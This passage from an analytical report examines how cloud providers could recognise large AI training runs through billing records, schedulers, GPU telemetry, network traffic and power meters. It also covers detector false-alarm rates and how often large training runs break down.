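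Billing staff know the number of chips, their peak speed and the rental time, but not the chips' utilisation. A bill for 69 million chip-hours could therefore be for very different amounts of computation.

| Average utilisation | Total from 69 million H100-hours |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100% | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

No large training run keeps its chips at peak speed for a month, so the last row is only an upper limit. It is more useful for ruling customers out than for identifying them. Even at full speed, a customer would need 28 million H100-hours, or about $76 million at $2.74 an hour, to reach 10^26 operations, so the provider can rule out anyone who has rented fewer hours. The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, as Heim and Egan's did. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which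 some developers use for part of their training, so a cautious provider would halve the cut-off to 14 million hours.

Ruling customers out in this way also assumes that they rent from no other provider. A developer could split a run between two providers, and both bills might stay below the cut-off. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended that providers estimate a customer's rate of computing as well as its total. A customer with 100,000 linked H100s can reach 10^26 operations within a month, however little it has spent so far.

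A bill also covers time when the chips do nothing. In an AWS sample bill, a customer reserves four servers for 48 hours and shuts them down an hour early. The customer pays for all 192 reserved server-hours, but pays for the Red Hat operating system only for the 188 server-hours when the servers were on. Billing records can thus separate reserved time from running time, at least for customers who pay for their operating system. They do not show whether a running server was busy or idle.

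The monthly total is a poorer guide than chip-hours to how much computing a customer bought, because prices vary so much between chips. Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That was more than three times October's price for completed H100 rentals. SpaceX's flat fee covers two sites and several kinds of chip, so even the price per chip is hard to work out.

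Heim and colleagues noted that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes charge for it, so some invoices contain another clue. A training cluster sends out little data, but a cluster running a public chatbot may not send much more, because text takes up very little space. A service would have to generate as much text as Llama 3 was trained on to send out 60 terabytes. Even a busy chatbot might therefore add little to the data charges, so a low charge would not prove that the customer was training.

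Outsiders know little about how providers combine these records. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that no major provider had published exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. They reasoned that every provider must have accurate internal systems because its income depends on them. That reasoning seems safe for chip-hours but weaker for utilisation, which a provider does not need to know to send a correct invoice.

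### Does a large order still mean training?

In 2024, Heim and colleagues described an order for tens of thousands of linked accelerators as a sign of training. That sign works only if few customers want that many for other purposes. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 shows that inference can now fill a cluster several times that size. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for inference, while SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2.

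Anthropic needed the machines quickly. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter. Anthropic had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude. It took a cluster with the chips and links for training because that cluster was available, so an observer could learn little from the links about what Anthropic wanted to do with it.

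This is one deal, struck during a shortage, and the account of its purpose comes from the companies involved. It does not show what share of the world's large clusters now runs inference. But the 2024 rule relied on such cases being rare, and this one involved more than 220,000 GPUs. The deal's other site, Colossus 2, is more confusing because it served two competing developers at once. When SpaceX filed its S-1, it was training its Grok 5 model there while also renting capacity to Anthropic.

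The warning system that Heim and Egan proposed in 2023 would now be of limited help with such a customer. They wanted providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reached, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The following estimate treats every GPU in Colossus 1 as an H100, which understates the cluster's capacity because some are newer. At 40% utilisation, Anthropic would trigger the first warning within a week and pass 10^26 operations every 13 days, even if it never trained a model there. SpaceX already knew when it signed the contract that Anthropic would be a very large customer, and the warnings would only confirm this.

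For other customers, the size of an order is still a useful sign. A company with few users and little revenue that asks for 100,000 linked GPUs has no obvious need for them for inference, and its credit file would show this. An order for a new cluster on one enormous network also still suggests training, since a customer planning only inference could save money with smaller groups of chips. Order size has weakened most as a sign for the established developers, because they have enough users to justify almost any order. They are also the companies most likely to train a frontier model.

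They also spend so much that one training run barely changes the total. At the October and AWS prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost between 2% and 4% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A run on Colossus 1 would add nothing to Anthropic's bill. If Anthropic moved 100,000 of the GPUs there from answering subscribers to training a model for 29 days, SpaceX would still charge it $1.25 billion that month.

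## What schedulers and monitoring systems show

If Anthropic moved 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 from answering subscribers to training a model, SpaceX's invoice would stay the same. But within seconds the GPUs would start working in step, traffic between the servers would start repeating in a cycle, and the building's power draw would start to pulse. A provider could look for these changes in its schedulers, which hold lists of jobs, and in the readings it takes from the machines. What it would find depends largely on how much of the cluster it still controls after handing it over to the customer.

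### Schedulers

A large rented cluster typically has two schedulers. One is the provider's own placement system, which assigns physical servers to customers' accounts. It has to keep an accurate list of these assignments. The list might show 4,000 servers in one building under a customer's name, but it doesn't show what work they are doing.

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a platform on which hundreds of internal users and partner companies train language models. The provider's site reliability engineers, who keep the service running and answer its alarms, could list the machines each customer rented, but they did not know how many jobs a customer was running or which machines each job used. They at least knew to expect training jobs, because the provider offers the platform for that purpose, but on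 a general-purpose cluster they would not know this either.

The second scheduler handles the customer's own jobs, and on bare metal the customer normally operates it. Its records would often be enough to identify a training job, because people tend to give their jobs descriptive names. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) sorted the jobs on an academic cluster into training, batch inference, serving and other work by searching the job records for keywords. This method relies on accurate names, and university researchers have no reason to disguise theirs. A provider renting out bare metal usually has no such records.

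Some customers buy a scheduler that the provider operates, so the provider's systems also hold the job records. CoreWeave advertises that its monitoring service, Observe, overlays hardware readings on the jobs in Kubernetes and Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters. Observe also adds alerts about failed servers and network faults to charts in Weights & Biases, a service developers use to track training runs. An engineer with access to those charts could see the training run directly, without having to infer it. CoreWeave promises customers the same view of their cluster that its own staff have, but this is a sales pitch, so it is weak evidence on whether staff routinely read job names.

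Providers can also see more about a customer's job on some managed services than on others. Jiang, Ren and colleagues write that Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI hide some settings from the provider for privacy, including the number of machines in a job and how the customer divides the model among them. The choice of a training service still strongly suggests that the customer is training a model.

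### Why training leaves a pattern

Without job records, the provider has to rely on how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues listed signs that all follow from the way training works: many linked chips, steady load, regular exchanges between servers, and light internet traffic.

In each step, the GPUs run the model forward on a batch of data, then run a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as only running the model forward on it. The GPUs then exchange results, which takes less power. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that, because every GPU has to wait for the others, thousands of them swing between high and low power together, so their swings add up instead of averaging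 out.

If 100,000 GPUs each drop their power by 200 watts at the same moment while they exchange results, the building's draw falls by 20 megawatts. If each drops at its own moment, most of the variation cancels and the total fluctuates by about 63 kilowatts (200 × √100,000 watts). The swing grows in proportion to the number of chips when they are synchronised, but only with the square root of that number when they are not.

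Researchers disagree about how deep the drop is. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models training as a cycle in which heavy computation fills 55% to 80% of each step, and assumes that power falls by about 30% during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, reports that large clusters with modern chips may shed 80% to 95% of their load within a fraction of a second. Software that overlaps the exchange with computation probably makes the drop shallower, so both figures could be right for different runs. Breakdowns and restarts also cause swings.

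Over a minute or more, the load looks steady because each training step repeats almost the same operations. Microsoft's monitoring system Moneo takes advantage of this by doubling the interval between readings while the peaks stay level and returning to the shortest interval when they change (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, *Moneo*).

Inference is less regular than training. Users send requests at unpredictable times, and the serving software adds requests to a batch and removes them at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. A company usually runs many copies of its model, and there is no need to synchronize them. Kimpson and colleagues therefore expect inference to spread its power fluctuations over a wide band of frequencies, and training to concentrate them around a single frequency.

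Some inference looks like training. Kimpson and colleagues name two kinds: groups of servers that only read incoming prompts under constant load, and bulk jobs that run a model through thousands of test questions. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge. The difference in internet traffic is already small.

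### The instruments and the staff who read them

A provider can take readings at several points between the chip and the building's power supply. Instruments closer to the chip give more detail but depend more on the customer's cooperation.

| Instrument | Main readings | Available on bare metal? | Staff most likely to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agent on the server | Activity of the GPUs, their memory and their links | Only if the customer accepts the provider's software | Site reliability engineers |
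| Management chip | Power, temperature, hardware faults | Yes | Hardware and fleet staff |
| Network switches | Which servers exchange data, when and how much | Yes, if the provider runs the network | Network and site reliability engineers |
| Storage service | Size and timing of reads and writes | Yes, if the customer uses the provider's storage | Storage engineers |
| Power meters | Draw of a rack or building | Yes | Facilities and power engineers |

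#### Agents and management chips

Moneo, a monitoring system that Microsoft deployed on Azure, its cloud service, runs a small program called an agent on each server. The agents read counters that the GPUs and network cards already keep, then send the readings to separate management servers, which store and chart them. Microsoft designed Moneo not to touch customers' code or data. Training speed with Moneo running was within 2% of the speed without it.

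Moneo also showed that GPU utilisation, the most common reading, can mislead anyone estimating a customer's total computation. It measures the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. When Jiang, Xiong and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-3, GPU utilisation was about 90%, but on average only about 20% of the chip's computing units were active. A provider that put 90% into the compute-accounting formula would overestimate the total several times over. It would need finer readings, which an ordinary dashboard may not show.

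On bare metal, a provider can run a monitoring agent only if the customer allows it. CoreWeave's customers evidently do, since the company offers detailed readings on its bare-metal clusters with no setup. But a customer who controls the operating system could also interfere with what the agent reports. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current GPUs offer few readings that an outsider could trust if a resourceful user tried to interfere with them. It proposes measuring a GPU's timing and memory behaviour directly instead. Those measurements indicate how heavily the GPU is working, which helps with compute accounting but does not identify the job.

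Most data-centre servers also contain a management chip, a small separate computer that tracks temperature and power and lets staff restart the machine remotely. It works even when the customer's operating system is off. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can read even a single accelerator's power draw without privileged access to the server. The people most likely to see these readings are those looking for failing hardware. CoreWeave's FleetOps team, for example, watches the company's whole fleet for common signs of deterioration.

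#### Network switches

Switches pass data between servers, and many providers record when each transfer started, which machines it connected, how large it was and how long it took, but not what it contained. Jiang, Ren and colleagues built LLMPrism to work out from these records alone what customers' training jobs were doing.

LLMPrism first groups the GPUs that exchange data with one another, because GPUs in different training jobs don't need to communicate. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, so one job can appear as several groups, and the program merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. It then uses transfer sizes to tell what each pair of GPUs is doing. Pairs that pass along partial results send transfers of one size, while pairs that combine results at the end of a step send transfers of many sizes. The program uses these end-of-step transfers to mark where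 each step ends and draw a timeline of the run for every GPU.

LLMPrism identified 19 separate jobs from one minute of traffic on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers checked the result with the internal customers who ran the jobs. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs, it classified every pair correctly, again from one minute of data. In another test, its timeline differed from the job's own logs by less than 0.3%.

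One of the main objections to relying on a provider's records is that a bill cannot distinguish one large run from several small ones. These results weaken that objection, because switch records can show whether 30,000 GPUs are working on a single job. The results also complicate the engineers' complaint, made by Huang and colleagues about cloud computing in general, that customers' work is opaque to the provider. Jiang, Ren and colleagues started from the same complaint and recovered the structure of the jobs without asking anyone.

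LLMPrism ran on a training platform, so it did not have to distinguish training from other workloads. Inference on a large model that needs several servers would also produce groups of GPUs that exchange data. The regular burst of traffic at the end of each training step would probably distinguish the two, but the researchers did not test this.

#### Storage and power

A training run's checkpoints appear in the provider's storage records as large writes at intervals, but only if the customer uses the provider's storage service. A cluster that serves a finished model writes much less and mostly reads the model when a new copy starts. None of the detection studies discussed here relies on storage records, so it is hard to say how reliable this sign would be.

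Power meters work without the customer's cooperation, and facilities staff have a reason to watch them closely. *EasyRider* explains that an ordinary cloud data centre runs tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs, so its total power use changes slowly, over minutes or hours. A large training run can change it every few seconds. Power engineers have to plan for such swings, so they may learn about a training run before it starts. If the provider installs equipment to smooth the swings, however, the run may be harder to spot later, because a meter between that equipment and the grid will record a flatter load. Only a meter closer to the chips will still record the full swings.

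### Tests of automatic detection

Researchers have tried to identify training automatically at three scales: a single chip, a server and a whole building. The most detailed data came from Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. Training was especially easy to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters. A provider would need a probe for every chip it wanted to check, and Kimpson and colleagues expect inspectors will rarely have such close access.

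#### Nine readings from a GPU

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) uses readings that a provider could collect far more easily. The researchers recorded nine basic readings once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing each way between the GPU and the rest of the server. Recent Nvidia GPUs supply all of these without slowing the job.

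The researchers made 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and turned each window into 166 numbers, including the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then used a classifier, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, to decide whether each window came from training.

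The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs held back from its training. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. It did almost as well with only five seconds of data. When the researchers left out one GPU model while building the classifier, it was still right at least 99% of the time on that model, so a provider might not need to rebuild the classifier for each new chip.

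Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a fixed cut-off could separate training from other work. They ran 286 forms of non-training work, mostly inference, and measured how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. About 35% fell within the range typical of training, so no cut-off would work, and the classifier had to track how the readings changed over time.

The 98.2% figure may not carry over to a frontier cluster. The researchers used at most eight GPUs in one server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that they did not test inference for many users at once, which is the most likely innocent explanation for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. They also used only Nvidia chips, whereas Anthropic trains on Amazon's and Google's as well. On the hardest deliberately disguised jobs, detection fell to between 43% and 87%.

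Larger runs may be easier to recognise, because communication between GPUs gave the classifier additional evidence. It detected at least 99.6% of the training that ran across several GPUs, even when the researchers had tried to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari expect the same for runs across many servers but have not tested any.

The paper's results also depend on readings that haven't been falsified. In its main cloud scenario, the provider controls the server's operating system and the customer controls only the programs running on it. On a bare-metal server, the customer controls both, so the provider would need the tamper-resistant hardware the paper calls for or would have to trust the readings from the customer's machine.

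#### One meter for a whole building

To simulate the power use of a whole building, Kimpson and colleagues needed a model of each kind of work. For training, they used Ko and Zhu's model but let the length of each step drift slowly, because overheated chips and congested links can change a run's pace. They built their own model of inference because Ko and Zhu had none.

They simulated five-minute stretches of power readings for a building in which one job, either training or inference, used 90% of the AI power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. Their detector looked for a pulse about once a second and used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow it as its frequency changed.

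With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, Kimpson and colleagues' detector caught at least 96% of the undisguised runs, however much their rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm caught 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. Their detector also caught every simulated run when training's share of the power fell to 20%, which suggests that the method could work in a building with several customers. The best deliberate disguise the researchers found hid 13% of runs for a full day, although in small experiments it nearly doubled the computation needed to train the model.

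Detection requires a fast meter. It held up with two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, but fell to 33% with one reading a second. A meter that logged only an average every few minutes would not show the pulse at all, however accurately it measured the total.

Nobody has yet checked these results against a real data centre, which is their main weakness. Ko and Zhu could not test their model numerically because data-centre operators keep such measurements private, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measured traces to check their model of inference against. The detector also searched only for pulses between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds apart, while steps in Meta's largest runs took about 20 seconds. The 96% result therefore does not cover these slower rhythms, though an inspector could search for them by analysing longer stretches of data.

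*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* was more pessimistic in 2024, judging that it would probably be difficult to tell what a chip is doing from power readings if a well-resourced state wanted to hide it. The newer experiments are more encouraging, but none has been run on a real cluster of thousands of GPUs.

### False alarms

A classifier that is right 98.2% of the time can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose that a provider has 1,000 large jobs that are not training and 10 that are. With a false-positive rate of 3.06%, the classifier would flag about 31 of the 1,000, and it would catch all or nearly all of the 10. The provider would have about 41 alarms, of which only a quarter were real. The general formula is:

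share of alarms that are real = (training runs × detection rate) ÷ (training runs × detection rate + other jobs × false-positive rate)

The next table uses the same mix of jobs and 98.9% detection rate, and changes only the false-positive rate, starting from the 5% that worried Heim and colleagues.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
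| 5% | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| 3.06% | 31 | 10 | 24% |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 91% |

Whether 31 false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. A provider could easily ask 41 customers what they were doing, especially since its account managers already know them. Sending all 41 names to a regulator would be more serious. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a provider to prefer fewer so that it doesn't accuse legitimate customers.

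The example also treats each job as a single test, but Rahman and Tajdari's rate applies to 30-second windows. A day has 2,880 of these, so at the same rate an innocent job would trigger about 88 alarms a day. A provider would have to judge a job over many windows. Random errors would then largely cancel, but a bulk inference job that resembled training would probably do so all day.

Kimpson and colleagues faced the same problem, since a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window means about three false alarms a day in a building with no large training run. They combined the windows into one running test, which raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. This works if errors in different windows are unrelated, as they mostly were in the simulation. In a real building, one unusual workload that isn't a large training run could cause errors for weeks.

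A provider can also reduce false alarms by checking only its largest customers. The example assumes 1,000 innocent jobs, but few providers would have nearly that many on clusters of 50,000 GPUs. With five such customers, none of them training, a 3.06% false-alarm rate would give about a one-in-seven chance of at least one false alarm. But most innocent jobs of that size would be inference for very large numbers of users, and the classifier has never been tested on those.

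### What providers are known to run

Providers already use many of these instruments. Microsoft deployed Moneo on Azure, AWS runs its health-monitoring agent on every HyperPod cluster, and CoreWeave includes Observe with its clusters at no extra charge. LLMPrism has run since October 2024 on the platform that Jiang, Ren and colleagues studied, and its timelines appear in the site reliability engineers' software. These systems check for faults, slow connections and wasted capacity, but they do not classify customers by whether they are training models.

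At least one provider has studied how power use differs between training and inference. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure data centres that found consistent differences between the two for language models. The study is good evidence that a provider can learn the pattern, but its purpose was to plan energy use, and it does not show that anyone used the pattern to check on a particular customer.

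The classifiers are still research projects. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on jobs they had run themselves and released the code so that others could try to defeat the classifier. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on real hardware but do not yet have the equipment. Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that providers could run known jobs on each type of cluster they offer, record the readings, and pool the results with other providers. Providers have the machines to do this on a larger scale than university researchers can.

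Even without a classifier, an engineer using LLMPrism can see how many GPUs a job uses and how long each step takes. Those two figures and the job's start date are most of what someone would need to make a rough estimate of its size in FLOP. But the alerts that draw attention to a job are unrelated to its size. In one case, average speed through some switches had dropped from the usual 100 to 180 gigabits per second to 30 to 60, and the engineers started looking for network congestion.

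## How often large training runs break down

Engineers usually look at a particular job because something has gone wrong with it, and in a large training run something goes wrong many times a day. Most public data on these faults comes from Meta and ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok), both of which train on their own machines. A provider renting out the same hardware should have similar fault rates, though it may learn of only some of the faults.

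### Meta's two counts

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the best-known count of interruptions. Over 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, the run stopped 466 times, about once every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware or change the training data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent more than 90% of its time training, and automated tools handled nearly all the restarts.

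Each GPU was fairly reliable. The run stopped unexpectedly once per 51,000 GPU-hours, which is nearly six years of work for a single GPU. But training was synchronous, so one faulty GPU could halt all 16,384.

Salpekar and colleagues have since published the causes of 678 unexpected interruptions to a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. They too attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware.

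| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal data bus | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| GPUs timed out waiting for one another, cause unknown | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
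| Wrong numerical results | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Operating system fault or reboot | Not listed | 77 (11%) |
| Other | 65 (16%) | 50 (7%) |

The Llama 3 paper lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1% of interruptions, but its count, 148 of 419, is 35%. The count is probably right, because the counts for all causes add up to 419 while the printed percentages add up to only 95%. Based on the counts, hardware caused 77% of interruptions, or 85% including network switches and cables, so the misprint doesn't change the conclusion that hardware caused most of them.

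Faulty GPUs fell from the most common cause of breakdowns to the fourth after Meta fixed particular defects and began removing misbehaving chips sooner. Memory errors became the main cause. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites a production study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more than twice the memory. If so, newer chips with even more memory may cause more of these breakdowns.

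### ByteDance's figures and a common unit

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs, or roughly one for every 14 jobs. Most of the jobs must have been small. In 17% of the incidents, engineers had stopped the job to change its code or data, and nothing had failed.

ByteDance also reported on two large jobs, each using 9,600 GPUs. One trained a conventional language model for three months and had 175 incidents. The other trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, and had 125 incidents in a single month. Without manual restarts, the totals are 155 and 94. These may still be slightly low, because they cover only incidents that ByteDance's recovery system resolved. The share of time spent on useful training reached 97%.

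To compare runs of different sizes, Salpekar and colleagues use interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs to a server, the formula is:

rate = interruptions ÷ days ÷ (number of GPUs ÷ 8,000)

Llama 3's training had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 2,048 servers, or about 3.8 per 1,000 server-days. The later Meta job had a rate of 2.3. The next table gives the other published figures in the same unit and shows how often a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail at each rate.

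| Source of the figure | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, conventional model | 1.4 | 80 minutes |
| Meta, job on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 50 minutes |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 2.6 | 44 minutes |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 3.8 | 30 minutes |
| Meta, planning figures for newer racks | 5.1 | 23 minutes |
| Meta, published figure for 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 18 minutes |

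In *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026) assume that each two-GPU tray fails once every 20,000 hours and that each 72-GPU rack has a rack-wide fault once every 10,000 hours. At those rates, something would fail about every half hour in their 73,728-GPU cluster. Even with the best arrangement of spare machines, they expect only 68.5% of the cluster's GPU time to go into productive work.

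Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* also estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes on average. It assumes that each H100 fails once every 50,000 hours, almost exactly the rate in the Llama 3 run, so the estimate adds little independent evidence.

Smaller jobs can have much higher rates. Wan and colleagues show ten days of training on 1,000 GPUs that consisted of 28 separate runs, partly because engineers kept changing the algorithm. That is about 22 restarts per 1,000 servers a day. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier Meta study in which a job on 1,024 GPUs failed every 7.9 hours, or about 24 failures per 1,000 servers a day. These rates probably depend more on how settled the code and the machines are than on the size of the job.

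### Why 18 minutes and not 50?

At the rate Meta measured on 32,000 GPUs, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give 80 a day, or one every 18 minutes. They call this figure an estimate in their introduction and production data later in the paper, and they do not explain why it is nearly three times the rate their own smaller job would suggest.

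The network might explain some of the difference, since a cluster spread over several buildings needs more switches and longer cables. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software GPUs use to exchange data, repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour if each link between a server and its switch failed once in five years. But at that rate, link failures would have caused 4.4 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in the 32,000-GPU job, almost twice the number Meta recorded from all causes. Meta attributed only 5% of that job's interruptions to switches and cables.

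New equipment is another possible explanation. *SIGMA* (2025) reports frequent disruptions when training on recently introduced accelerators. Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster was new, although the H100s it used were no longer new to the company. Age can also increase failures, and Wan and colleagues thought that long use had made their machines more prone to failure towards the end of the two large jobs. The 18-minute figure may also come from a short period, because Meta could seldom spare so many GPUs for experiments.

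Meta has not explained the difference between 18 and 50 minutes, so it seems safest to treat them as a range. A provider hosting a run of this size should expect about 30 to 80 breakdowns a day.

### What a stop looks like from outside

Inference clusters use the same hardware as training clusters and have the same kinds of faults. When an inference server fails, it normally takes down one copy of the model while the other copies keep answering requests. In synchronous training, one failed server also stops thousands of healthy ones.

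Lao and colleagues obtained timings from one of the largest cloud providers for a production job on 8,192 GPUs. Interruptions lasted 6.5 minutes on average. Stopping the job and cleaning up took half a minute, finding replacement servers took a minute and a half, and restarting the training software took the remaining 4.5 minutes.

Other stops last much longer. Wan and colleagues explain that a job can hang, making no progress and producing no error message, until a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes. They needed more than an hour and a half to diagnose one such case by hand.

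These breakdowns show up in the site's power draw. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes swings of tens of megawatts, which can also happen when the whole job starts or shuts down. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, explain that a GPU's power can fall almost to its idle level while it waits. If 98,000 GPUs each dropped by 500 watts when a job stopped, the site's power draw would fall by 49 megawatts. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centres and the electricity grid, reports that power can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a large job starts or recovers from a fault.

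A stop is easier to measure than the regular pulse of training steps, because a meter that records only five-minute averages would miss the pulse but register a ten-minute stop. The provider could then compare the time of the drop with its fault records. If activity dropped on 12,000 servers in the same minute that one of them reported a memory error, they were very probably working on a single job. Ordinary inference would be unlikely, but the job might not be training, since large scientific simulations can also run in step.

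Some faults slow a run down without stopping it, so counts of interruptions leave them out. *MCCL* cites evidence that slowdowns caused by network congestion last 72 minutes on average. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, reports that when one GPU runs slowly, the others in the job spend more time waiting and use less power. The resulting drop in power is smaller than when a job stops completely, and would be harder to interpret.

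#### Who else sees the drop

A sudden drop in power use also matters to the electric utility. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, write that utilities may limit how fast a customer's load can rise or fall. Utilities also compare planned with actual use over periods of 5 to 15 minutes, and a large difference can lead to a financial penalty or an order to cut consumption. A ten-minute breakdown is long enough to show up in this comparison. The utility would see that a large load had disappeared and come back, but would have no direct way of knowing why.

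Staff at the provider may try to trace a power problem to a particular customer's job. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes an on-call facilities engineer who gets an alert, looks at the power trace and messages people to find out which job is responsible. Oracle, which rents out large GPU clusters, presents this as a typical scene, with no date or customer attached, so it is weaker evidence than an incident report. But the article also says that operators often limit GPU power until they are confident that a job's power use is acceptable, which requires staff to study the power use of one particular customer's job.

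#### Smoothing

Companies have begun to smooth out these swings. Ardestani and colleagues describe a program that gives GPUs meaningless calculations to do whenever the training job goes quiet. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, which would fill a gap of about 66 megawatts across their cluster of 83,000. The program completely removed the regular training pulses and reduced performance by less than 3%.

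A complete stop in training is probably harder to hide than the short dips in power between steps. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a built-in smoothing feature that keeps power above a set floor for a set time after work stops, then lowers it gradually. According to Choukse and colleagues, either the provider or the customer can configure it. A long stop would still appear on the meter, but as a later and more gradual decline. Batteries in the racks could cover the dips between steps. Choukse and colleagues doubted that installing enough batteries to cover the starting and stopping of a whole job would be worth the cost, because such events are rare. At 80 failures a day they would be less rare, and the batteries might be worth the cost.

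A provider can also learn more about a job by helping to smooth its power draw. Choukse and colleagues point out that most large clouds give the customer's virtual machine direct control of its GPUs, so the provider and the customer must work closely together to smooth power in software. The software may also need adjusting when the training job changes. A provider that helps a customer set it up will know that the customer runs large synchronous jobs, even if they no longer show up on the power company's meter.

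### Restarting only part of the job

Meta's newer training method should make breakdowns less conspicuous. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on 98,000 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 groups of 8,192. Each group had a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data, and the groups combined their results at the end of every step.

The researchers then shut one group down. The other 11 waited for a 60-second timer to expire, reconnected without it and repeated the interrupted step. After that they trained at their usual speed while the failed group restarted. Once it was ready, it copied the model's current state from a healthy group and rejoined, adding nothing to the combined result for its first step.

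Salpekar and colleagues calculate the benefit for a failure every 18 minutes. Under the old method, all the GPUs stop for ten of those minutes. Under the new one, they all stop for three minutes, and then 11 of the 12 groups work for the seven minutes that the failed group still needs:

old method: (18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44%

new method: (8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%, but only 11/12 produces the published result of 80%.

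The three-minute figure is partly a projection. In the test, the job stalled for about three minutes when the group failed and another 100 seconds when it came back. Salpekar and colleagues traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a software bug and to Meta's power smoother, which the stop had triggered. They expected their fixes to remove this delay but had not yet repeated the test. The formula gives about 72% with the measured stalls. The new method's advantage also depends on the disputed failure rate. If failures came every 50 minutes, the old method would achieve 80% and the new one about 93%.

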